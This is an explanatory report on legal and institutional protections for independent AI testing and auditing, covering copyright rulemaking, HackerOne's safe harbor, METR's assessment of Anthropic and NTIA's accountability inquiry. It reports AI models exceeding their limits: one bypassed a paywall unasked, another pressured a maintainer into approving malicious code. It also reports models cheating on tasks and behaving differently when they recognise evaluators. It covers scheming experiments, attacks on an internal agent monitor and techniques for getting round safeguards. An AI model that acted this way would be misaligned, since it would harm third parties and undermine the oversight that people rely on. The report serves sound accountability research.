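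- **Breadth:** The disc licensors pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions, so an exemption for AI research might let people break the locks on those too. ACT feared damage to "all software markets".
- **Timing:** AI was new and Congress was still considering how to regulate it, so a copyright proceeding was the wrong place to make the rules.
- **Cause:** The researchers had not identified a lock that they needed to break. Their real obstacle was the contract they had accepted when they opened an account.

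The third and most damaging objection came from a lawyer for Joint Creators II, who told the hearing that if fear of breaking the terms of service was stopping projects, an exemption would not help, because the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract.

The supporters replied that AI companies did use a kind of lock, such as account requirements, caps on the number of requests, and filters that block certain prompts. They explained how a researcher might get around each one. The academics added that fear of losing an account could be enough to stop a project, and that the threat of liability under Section 1201 made the problem worse. This was true, but it partly conceded the opponents' point, because a company can close an account without relying on copyright law.

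The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises the Register on these requests. In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), NTIA supported an exemption modeled on the one for security research, but doubted that several of the barriers on the researchers' list were locks in the legal sense. If the Register found that they were, NTIA recommended granting the exemption, because the researchers had otherwise made their case. If not, it wanted the Register to say so explicitly, because the uncertainty was holding back useful research. As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading the existing security exemption to include some AI research.

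### Why the losing side was pleased

In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. She had first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that run on a company's own computers and that users reach over the internet, because supporters had not shown that Section 1201 was obstructing research on anything else. Even if granted, the narrowed exemption would not have covered a risk score like COMPAS, which is not generative AI.

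Perlmutter accepted that copyright might protect some of the software and that the research was probably not infringing. The request failed because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own services, not from Section 1201, and the methods they described probably did not violate that section. Even with an exemption, a developer could still have closed a researcher's account.

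IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the result as a defeat. The headline also shows how poorly people understood the gap in the existing exemption, which already covered security research. Supporters wanted an exemption for other kinds of research.

The Hacking Policy Council told AI testers that they had cause to celebrate. It had asked the Copyright Office to confirm that common testing methods do not violate Section 1201, and the Register's reasons did this for three of them:

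- using prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after the company has closed the old one
- getting around a cap on the number of requests

If a developer threatens a researcher under Section 1201 for one of these, the researcher can now cite the government's view that the section doesn't apply. This is useful because such threats work mainly by frightening people who can't afford to find out whether the threat is sound. But a court could disagree with the Register, so an exemption would have been safer. Section 1201 also probably still forbids breaking encryption to study bias, which the Register's view doesn't cover.

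The other laws are also unchanged. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban may comply with copyright law but still break the terms of service. The company could also argue that the ban revoked the researcher's permission to use the system, and *Van Buren* left open whether a ban has that effect under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Perlmutter wrote that the refusal was not a judgment on the value of the research and suggested that Congress might want to act. She invited researchers to return in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was the obstacle.

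### The 2027 round

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun the next round, its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. New petitions were due by August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the office published a notice that sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22.

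None of the ten classes is known to cover research into AI trustworthiness. In the investment newsletter *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, Gayed (2026) names about six: captioning, disc playback, changing the software on smart televisions, two for video games, and repair. If the remaining classes also leave out AI research, its supporters have missed the deadline for this round. The exemptions from this round will run until October 2030.

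The Register does intend to renew the exemption for good-faith security research in its current form, so it would still be uncertain whether a test for bias counts. Gayed also found that the office used the notice to confirm an existing exemption that lets researchers at nonprofit institutions break locks to compile training data for AI models, within certain limits. These researchers therefore have clearer permission to break a lock to build a model than to test someone else's model for discrimination.

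### HackerOne writes a promise for companies to adopt

In 2024, the Justice Department said it was exploring protection for people who report AI flaws. HackerOne pressed the department for guidance on how the 2022 policy applied to AI, but by January 2026 had decided not to wait and wrote its own Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. This is a standard promise for companies to adopt, modeled on the one HackerOne had offered for ordinary security research since 2022.

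A company that adopts the AI version agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized. HackerOne says this includes taking no legal action, giving researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and supporting them if someone else brings a claim over the authorized work. The promise covers tests of a model's behavior, including unintended outputs and ways around its safeguards, so a tester who gets a racist answer does not have to present it as a security flaw.

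HackerOne also proposes three principles that make such promises harder to evade. Protection should apply from the start of the work, so that a researcher does not have to accept new terms when submitting a report. The company should not decide alone whether the researcher acted in good faith; if they disagree, they should look to the field's accepted practices. And the company should not withdraw protection afterwards because it dislikes the outcome.

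A researcher with these terms in writing would be much safer than one relying on the 2022 policy. But the promise applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't open more systems to testing. HackerOne's published list of commitments also includes nothing about suspended accounts, so it falls short of the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

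The larger weakness is that companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbor. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs, but leaves the AI version off until the company selects it. The announcement named no company that had adopted the AI version. It listed Anthropic, Lufthansa and Goldman Sachs as HackerOne customers, but customers can leave the AI version off.

CyberScoop found that the leading developers kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network through applications and assigns their projects, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who test its information systems only to find a reportable vulnerability. They may do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw exists, and may not remove or delete data. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish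 but wants to coordinate the timing.

### How far may a good-faith tester go?

Good faith is harder to judge when a tester gets deep into a company's systems. Suppose a security startup sends AI agents into a developer's business systems through another company's software. The agents reach confidential records, and the startup announces its success.

The developer might accuse the startup of going beyond the rules of its bug bounty. The startup might reply that it had followed normal standards of security research.

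The startup would also gain valuable publicity, which seems to conflict with a definition that allows the tester only one purpose. But many security researchers hope a discovery will bring them customers or a better job. If that disqualified them, the policy would protect hardly anyone, so the purpose of the test has to matter more than what the tester hopes to gain.

The harder disagreement is about how far a tester may go. A researcher who finds a way into a company's files can prove the flaw with minimal access. Reading the files proves little more about the flaw, but it may show the company how much a thief could take, and companies often dismiss a flaw until somebody shows them. A rule like Anthropic's, which allows only the minimum, favors stopping once the flaw is proven. The startup could reasonably answer that nobody would have understood the danger if its agents had stopped there.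 Whether it acted in good faith would depend partly on what the agents opened and copied, and on what the startup did to restrain them, since automated agents can do a lot of damage before a person notices.

A developer can authorize an attack on its own systems, but not on a supplier's software. Even under HackerOne's terms, the developer could only promise to support the researchers if the supplier made a claim against them, and that promise would cover only work the developer had authorized.

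Even so, this would be an ordinary break-in, and researchers have had decades to work out how to behave responsibly in those. HackerOne settles such arguments by consulting these accepted practices. Far fewer exist for testing a model's answers. A security tester can prove a flaw by reading one stranger's file and then stop, but measuring a bias can take thousands of queries, which a developer watching its logs might mistake for an attack.

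## The safety organizations' case: developers' claims about dangerous models need checking from inside

Safety organizations worry most about models that nobody outside the company can access, whereas fairness researchers and bug hunters can usually start with an ordinary account. A developer's staff often use a model before its release, and some models never go on sale. During this internal use, the model may write the company's code and run its experiments. If it disabled its monitors or copied itself to another machine, the damage would occur before any customer could use it.

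The known incidents are minor next to that, but they began inside companies, where a tester with a consumer account could not have found them. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's live systems during internal testing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists a smaller case among related stories, in which Claude, without being asked, got past a paywall to collect Georgia vote counts for an internal statistics project at Anthropic.

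Developers keep some of what they know about such risks private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic offers to show this information to outside evaluators instead of publishing it. The safety organizations broadly accept this arrangement but don't think the public should have to take the company's summary on trust.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report if it had relied on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Ordinary readers had little chance of spotting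 the miscount because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains, the survey was among the non-public evidence that the report only summarized.

Testing from outside may not settle the matter either, because a model can behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do. An assessor would therefore like to see records of how a model behaves in real work, which only the company has.

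### What the visitors get to see

Some assessors run their own tests, while others check whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions. A member of Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck complains that papers on auditing repeatedly treat these two jobs as one, although they require quite different skills.

Apollo Research is best known for testing. In its experiments on "scheming", Apollo gives a model a goal and lets it find documents suggesting, for example, that its developer plans to replace it. Apollo then checks whether the model switches off its oversight or lies about what it has done. Buck counts these experiments among those whose published conclusions don't depend on hidden facts.

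When UK AISI and METR test for dangerous capabilities, they withhold some of the evidence themselves. They have good reason to, since a published set of questions about making a virus would help people who want to make one, and developers could train their models on it. The tests can also go wrong. In one UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code, according to Anthropic. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, Bot Mutiny reports. Outside testers often get only a few days with a model, which leaves little time to repeat an experiment that has gone wrong.

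When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning and used another AI to search through it. The search found many cases of the model cheating on tasks, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also filled in an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. That confidence depends on OpenAI having answered truthfully. OpenAI had some material removed from the published report: details of the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said the removals did not affect the conclusions.

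METR has asked to see material withheld from the public when it reviews a company's own safety report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the full and redacted drafts, so the reviewers could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also drew on an unredacted version. METR admitted after the 2025 pilot that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

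In 2026 METR began looking at companies as well as models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, which covered the four weeks to March 16. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted in the text, the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. METR and Redwood also spent three weeks inside OpenAI attacking the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's claim.

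### Four levels of assurance

The terms of these visits vary from one contract to the next, and outsiders rarely see the contracts. This is one of the main complaints in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. They also object that developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Most third-party assessments involve no such visit and rely on public information and public products. From these, an outsider usually cannot tell exactly how the company ran a test, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether somebody toned down a bad finding.

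Brundage and colleagues treat verifying a developer's claims and judging its practices against standards as separate tasks. An honest company could pass the first and fail the second. For example, it might truthfully say that it protects a model's weights with a single password, which would be far too weak a safeguard.

The audit should cover the whole company, including models it uses only in-house, its computing hardware, and how its managers decide whether something is safe. A model can test well even if the company keeps the weights where an employee could steal them. The paper covers misuse, theft of models or data, unintended behavior, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

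Audits also differ in how much they can prove, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch AI agents that misbehave on its internal systems. What an outsider could conclude from an audit of that claim would depend on the level:

- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. An outsider could conclude that the monitor worked in the tests, if the company described it honestly.
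- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more private information, leans less on the company's statements and looks at the company more broadly. An outsider could also learn whether staff actually use the monitor and respond to its alarms.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still less for granted and examines a fuller range of the company's systems, processes and risks. An outsider could believe the claim without leaning much on the company's word.
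- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the result, such as a second set of logs.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level of auditing then in practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so even a developer that gave auditors full access could not currently prove to outsiders that it had hidden nothing important.

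An audit also becomes outdated, since a company may change a model or the software around it within days. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and automatically withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer apply. METR's dated assessment windows are a modest version of this.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most ambitious assessment so far addressed how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that is due to AI. No outsider could have answered these questions. If each model helps build the next, the gap between generations may shrink, leaving less time to find a problem before a more capable model arrives.

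METR worked on this from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. This was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received permission to use the unreleased models itself.

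The date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees was particularly useful. These dates let METR place models the company never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump, and the public could not have seen this from product launches.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

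The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so the estimate is less certain than it looks. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure for Anthropic dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A rising score on tasks with clear answers also doesn't measure how quickly a model is improving at messier work.

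METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI but called this a guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and used that right to publish a table of the missing evidence, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

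Anthropic explained the cuts by saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and responsible scaling officer, conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, and a safety organization that fears a race has some reason to welcome it, but the cuts also suit Anthropic commercially. METR reported the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

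### What the public version left out

Private access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written internally. In August 2026, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's public statement that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same risk report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two times.

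METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false, but it would have led readers to think the company was well below two when it was very close.

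The line mattered because Anthropic had tied a warning threshold to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra judged from the public version that Anthropic had already passed the point its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's securities filing that week said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

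Anthropic might have made the change without METR. But the safety organizations say a public account will hide this kind of discrepancy, and METR found it only because it had both versions of the report.

### Can a guest criticize the host?

All of this happened because Anthropic allowed it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no power that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied.

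In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go to the staff drinks on Friday find it hard to criticize people who have become almost their friends. But he also says auditors need access to people more than to documents. It is difficult to see how they could get that access without risking friendships that make criticism harder.

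METR relies partly on rules to protect its independence. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of the models, and it kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. When it turned out that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised that the company will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, still expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter.

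METR can also point to the criticism it published of two Anthropic risk reports in one year. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future for criticizing redactions. Redwood's answer is that it depends little on official relationships with developers, so Buck says being shut out would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

These are decent replies to the charge that invited assessors will keep quiet, but weaker replies to the charge that they have no power. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, and could only tell the public that the check had been dropped.

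An assessor that assumes the worst when a developer refuses to share information can lose credibility. AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers, once marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little. Buck recalls that some people at Google DeepMind then found the grades less credible. If the assessor makes its best guess instead, a company with something to hide benefits from hiding it. Only somebody with the power to demand the information can avoid both problems, which is why many in the field want audits that developers cannot refuse.

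### Why safe harbor comes second

A safe harbor would not have helped METR at Anthropic, because it does not give researchers access to an unreleased model's scores or an internal forecast. Invited assessors also have little need for one, because their contracts permit testing that the terms for ordinary users forbid. Organizations that work this way naturally put their effort into the terms of access. Some also worry about giving legal protection to anyone who tries to get weapons instructions out of a model.

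The clearest support for both demands comes from Brundage and colleagues. One of their eight recommendations is that policymakers and developers provide safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. Three of the paper's authors work at METR and two at Apollo, though the paper warns that authorship does not commit anyone's employer, or even the author, to every claim in it. Their proposed protection is narrower than the one Longpre and colleagues proposed. It would apply only to auditors who follow established best practices, which might exclude an artist probing an image generator from a home computer, and it must not leave a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

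Safety organizations may have more use for a safe harbor than their priorities suggest. Much of their testing, including work like Apollo's on scheming, can be done on models already on sale. An assessor that could continue this work after a dispute with a developer would risk less by publishing an unwelcome finding. Redwood is already roughly in this position, but METR is not, since it has six people working in Anthropic's offices.

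## What the groups told the US government in 2023 and 2024

In April 2023 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that later advised on the copyright exemption, asked the public how to hold companies accountable for their AI systems. Digital-rights groups, a security firm, safety organizations and developers all responded to the same questions, so their demands are easy to compare. Independent audits had wide support outside industry and some within it. Only a few commenters asked for legal protection for researchers.

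### Thirty-four questions

NTIA published its request in the Federal Register (2023) on April 13 and gave the public until June 12 to reply. It asked how audits, assessments and certifications could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system was "trustworthy". The agency used that word to cover safety, security, privacy and fairness, among other things, so people worried about biased hiring software or AI-designed weapons could all respond. It also asked how far a single team could check for all these qualities at once.

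Several of the 34 questions concerned the obstacles that outside testers face. NTIA asked:

- what outside audits are most useful for, and what companies' own assessments are most useful for
- when in a system's life an audit should happen, and how often
- which policies would give researchers and other third parties easier access
- what prevents independent audits, "whether cooperative or adversarial"
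- whether terms of service, trade secrets or nondisclosure agreements get in the way
- what audits cost, and who should pay

NTIA uses "audit" for work ranging from cooperative assessments by people the company invites to adversarial audits, which the company does not help with. ProPublica's test of COMPAS would count as adversarial. Groups with very different work in mind could therefore all tell NTIA that they supported audits.

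### Who replied

NTIA announced that it had received more than 1,400 comments. According to the report it produced from them, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), about 1,250 individuals wrote for themselves. Nearly half of these people objected to companies training generative AI on copyrighted work without the owners' consent, payment or credit. That was the most common complaint, ahead of discrimination and misuse.

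About 175 comments came from organizations or from people writing on behalf of an institution. Companies and trade associations sent 48% of these, advocacy nonprofits 37%, and universities and other research bodies 15%.

Much of industry opposed compulsory outside audits. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. TechNet, a trade association, thought it was too early to require audits, and the Developers Alliance wanted companies to assess their own risks voluntarily. BSA, which represents software companies, accepted a legal duty to assess high-risk systems but wanted companies to do the assessments themselves.

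Their best argument was that nobody had agreed what an AI auditor should measure. An accountant compares a company's books with published rules, but an AI auditor often has no such rules, so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Also, few people could do the work. The research group GovAI conceded this, although it wanted the government to require third-party audits of foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks.

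### What each side asked for

Three filers focus on fairness. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit, has written civil-rights standards for hiring software. Data & Society studies the social effects of technology, and Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project works on tools for outside auditors. Trail of Bits, a security firm, also filed.

Two safety groups filed: the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic and OpenAI filed as developers. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group also filed.

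The table shows positions that Goodman attributes to the organizations. A dash does not mean that an organization opposed the idea or left it out of its filing.

| Filer | What to audit | Who should do it | With what access | Protection for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Systems before and after release, including effects on human rights | Independent auditors | Information about training data, intended uses and how the system works | — |
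| Data & Society | Systems in the setting where people use them | Auditors with a source of money other than the company | — | — |
| Mozilla's audit-tools project | — | External auditors | Data, with custom tools to collect it | Safe harbor against retaliation for unfavorable results |
| Trail of Bits | Whether a system does what its maker claims | Independent assessors | — | — |
| ARC | Dangerous capabilities | Outside auditors; the company itself where it cannot safely share access | Retraining, and whatever a thief of the model would have | — |
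| Center for AI Safety | Security, safety culture and technical safety at frontier developers | A certifier, before release | — | — |
| Anthropic | How models stand up to adversarial testing before release | NIST, the federal standards agency, or outside researchers | Enough for that testing | — |
| OpenAI | Risks of highly capable models before release | — | — | — |
| Stanford's center | Foundation models | Researchers | Access required by government but dependent on the provider's consent | — |
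| AI Policy and Governance Working Group | Risks from a regularly updated list | Accredited auditors and qualified researchers | Access required by government, at varying depths | Narrow safe harbor from undue liability and retaliation |

The first column shows the familiar difference over which harms matter, but CDT and ARC both thought that testing a system for its intended use before release was not enough. CDT thought a system might behave differently once an employer or a landlord was using it. ARC was concerned that someone might retrain a model or combine it with other tools, and so get it to do things its maker never intended.

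The groups needed different kinds of access. As Goodman points out, a researcher looking for unlawful discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs. ARC wanted auditors to have the same access as a thief who had stolen the model, including the ability to alter it. It also proposed an arrangement modeled on that of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which keeps a team inside every major bank in the city. Nearly three years later, METR tried something similar at Anthropic, although banks, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss their examiners.

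Stanford asked for access to be required, but a provider could presumably still withhold its consent. Anthropic made a firmer request, for mandatory testing before release. OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments on testing before release, but it also supported government licenses for future models more capable than any yet shown to be safe.

The safety organizations and the security firm disagreed about licensing. The Center for AI Safety wanted developers of powerful models to obtain certification before release. Trail of Bits objected to a general licensing scheme because definitions of AI were so broad that they would cover ordinary software. A rule limited to frontier models might have met that objection, but it would have missed most of the hiring and lending systems that worry fairness researchers.

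The groups also disagreed about what an auditor should decide. Trail of Bits wanted audits to check a company's verifiable claims. Such an audit gives a fairly clear yes or no, but a company that claims very little about fairness can pass it easily. CDT noted that a bias audit may need a limit on how much a system's performance can vary by race or gender, and that choosing the limit is a value judgment. After the dispute over COMPAS, engineers could not be expected to make that judgment alone.

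### Parallel filings, and few requests for protection

Goodman cites no joint filing by the three groups. The Working Group's collective comment demanded both audits and protection for researchers. The other filings came separately from organizations that had reached similar conclusions.

Some of that similarity came from the questionnaire. NTIA had asked about audits, so people who might have preferred a ban, a tax or a new liability law wrote about audits. Their support could also be conditional. In August 2023, two months after the deadline, Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published a joint framework for AI policy, which Goodman also quotes. They warned that rules built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the largest companies, especially if the companies do the audits or hire the auditors. They wanted companies to prove that their products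 were not harmful.

Protection for researchers had much less support. According to Goodman, only a small minority of commenters discussed safe harbors at all. Besides the Working Group and Mozilla's project, researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted legal protection for people who study algorithms. ACT-IAC, a nonprofit that brings together government and the technology industry, suggested liability waivers for external auditors and a right to publish their reviews.

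Goodman does not cite any safety organization or frontier developer asking for this protection. Her citations are only examples, so one may have asked for it, but their absence is consistent with the priority these groups give to access from inside.

Security researchers also asked for a better way to report flaws. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit, proposed copying the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives each known software flaw a standard name so that people know they are discussing the same one. Google DeepMind suggested bug bounties for AI.

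### What NTIA recommended in March 2024

On March 27, 2024, NTIA (2024) issued eight sets of recommendations. It reasoned that a company becomes accountable in three steps: the company discloses information, independent evaluators use that information to test its claims, and somebody imposes consequences if the system fails. Disclosure achieves little unless a regulator, court or customer acts on it.

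The recommendation that mattered most to audit campaigners was that federal agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI "as needed". Some systems would need evaluation both before and after release. High risk meant a high risk to people's rights or safety, so the proposal could cover both a discriminatory lending system and a dangerous frontier model.

According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, told reporters that the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", such as those that directly affect people's physical safety or health. He compared these audits to the financial audits of public companies.

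Critics in industry had argued that audits should wait for standards. Goodman agreed that the standards were missing but recommended starting anyway, with auditors publishing their methods so that others could judge the work. She had co-written an article that coined the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a system look better than it is. To guard against such audits, NTIA wanted the government to develop guidelines for audits and standards for certifying auditors.

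The objection came up again in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), where Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that the United States should encourage businesses to hire developers and engineers rather than divert the money to auditors and lawyers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks, which can change as quickly as the technology. But these frameworks can also lapse quickly, and a company with something to hide has little reason to adopt them.

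Many of the other requests made it into the recommendations in some form:

- **Access:** Agencies should support tools that let researchers and evaluators examine AI systems, with safeguards for privacy, security and intellectual property.
- **Resources:** The government should help pay for test data, computing power, training and outside red teaming, including through bounties.
- **Public records:** A federal body could keep registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits.
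- **Government contracts:** Suppliers should have to adopt sound practices for evaluating and managing AI.

Goodman was more cautious about licensing than the Center for AI Safety or OpenAI. She thought it impractical to certify every AI system in advance and noted the concern that compulsory licenses would protect established companies from new competitors. But the recommendations allowed for mandatory certification of some high-risk systems.

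The eight recommendations in the executive summary do not include legal protection for researchers or mention a safe harbor. Goodman did recognize that testers faced legal risks and that *Van Buren* had not fully removed their fears. But the chapter on liability says only that the options should be examined thoroughly, with input from both affected communities and those who would benefit.

One difficulty may have been the term "safe harbor", which some commenters used for protecting companies that made a sincere effort to reduce risk. Senator Dick Durbin warned NTIA against exempting developers from liability for harm, and others shared that concern. The Working Group wanted protection for both industry and researchers. Simply endorsing safe harbors could therefore have sounded like endorsing immunity for AI companies.

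The access recommendation also favored testers who need special access. Goodman wanted somebody to vet researchers before they saw sensitive parts of a system, and to monitor and limit what they did there. Those controls make sense for an assessor examining a model's weights, but they don't help a reporter or an artist who has an ordinary account and mainly wants to keep it.

Later in 2024, NTIA came closer to helping outside researchers when it gave conditional support to the copyright exemption. It could not have granted a general safe harbor, because it advises on policy and cannot change the anti-hacking law or a company's terms of service.

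### After the change of administration

The same limit left the audit recommendations dependent on other agencies, Congress or the White House to carry them out. The report also relied partly on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. For example, its proposal for audit guidelines included testing and evaluation work that the order had assigned to NIST. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

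The new administration continued testing but changed its purpose. Goodman had welcomed the creation of the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the next month, supported evaluating frontier models for these risks. It also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from NIST's AI risk management framework.

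NTIA had taken its definition of "trustworthy" from that framework, which defined fairness and security as parts of the same goal. The 2025 plan kept much of what the safety organizations had wanted from government testing but gave the fairness researchers far less. Because the alliance had only filed similar comments, it had no common position from which to object.

Rules for the government's own use of AI changed less. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden-era guidance but still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them and to assess their effects. The term covers systems that significantly affect people's rights or safety, so the rules could still apply to bias in a federal benefits system. They apply to the agency that uses a system and do not require its developer to give an independent auditor access.

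## The 2024 open letter for a safe harbor

On March 5, 2024, three weeks before NTIA issued its recommendations, a group of researchers published an open letter on an MIT website asking AI companies for the protection that few of the agency's commenters had mentioned. Lucas Mearian reported in *Computerworld* that researchers at MIT, Princeton and Stanford had drafted the letter and sent it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney.

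DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the signatories' two requests. The first was a legal safe harbor for good-faith research into the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, as long as researchers followed established rules for disclosing flaws. The second was for companies to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications for access. This would protect researchers who followed the rules from losing their accounts, and companies would no longer choose their own evaluators.

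Longpre and colleagues released their 23-author paper the same day as the letter. It gave the reasons for the requests and included draft wording that companies could copy. The requests covered only systems already open to the public, so the campaign did little to address the safety organizations' main concern.

### Who wrote it and who signed it

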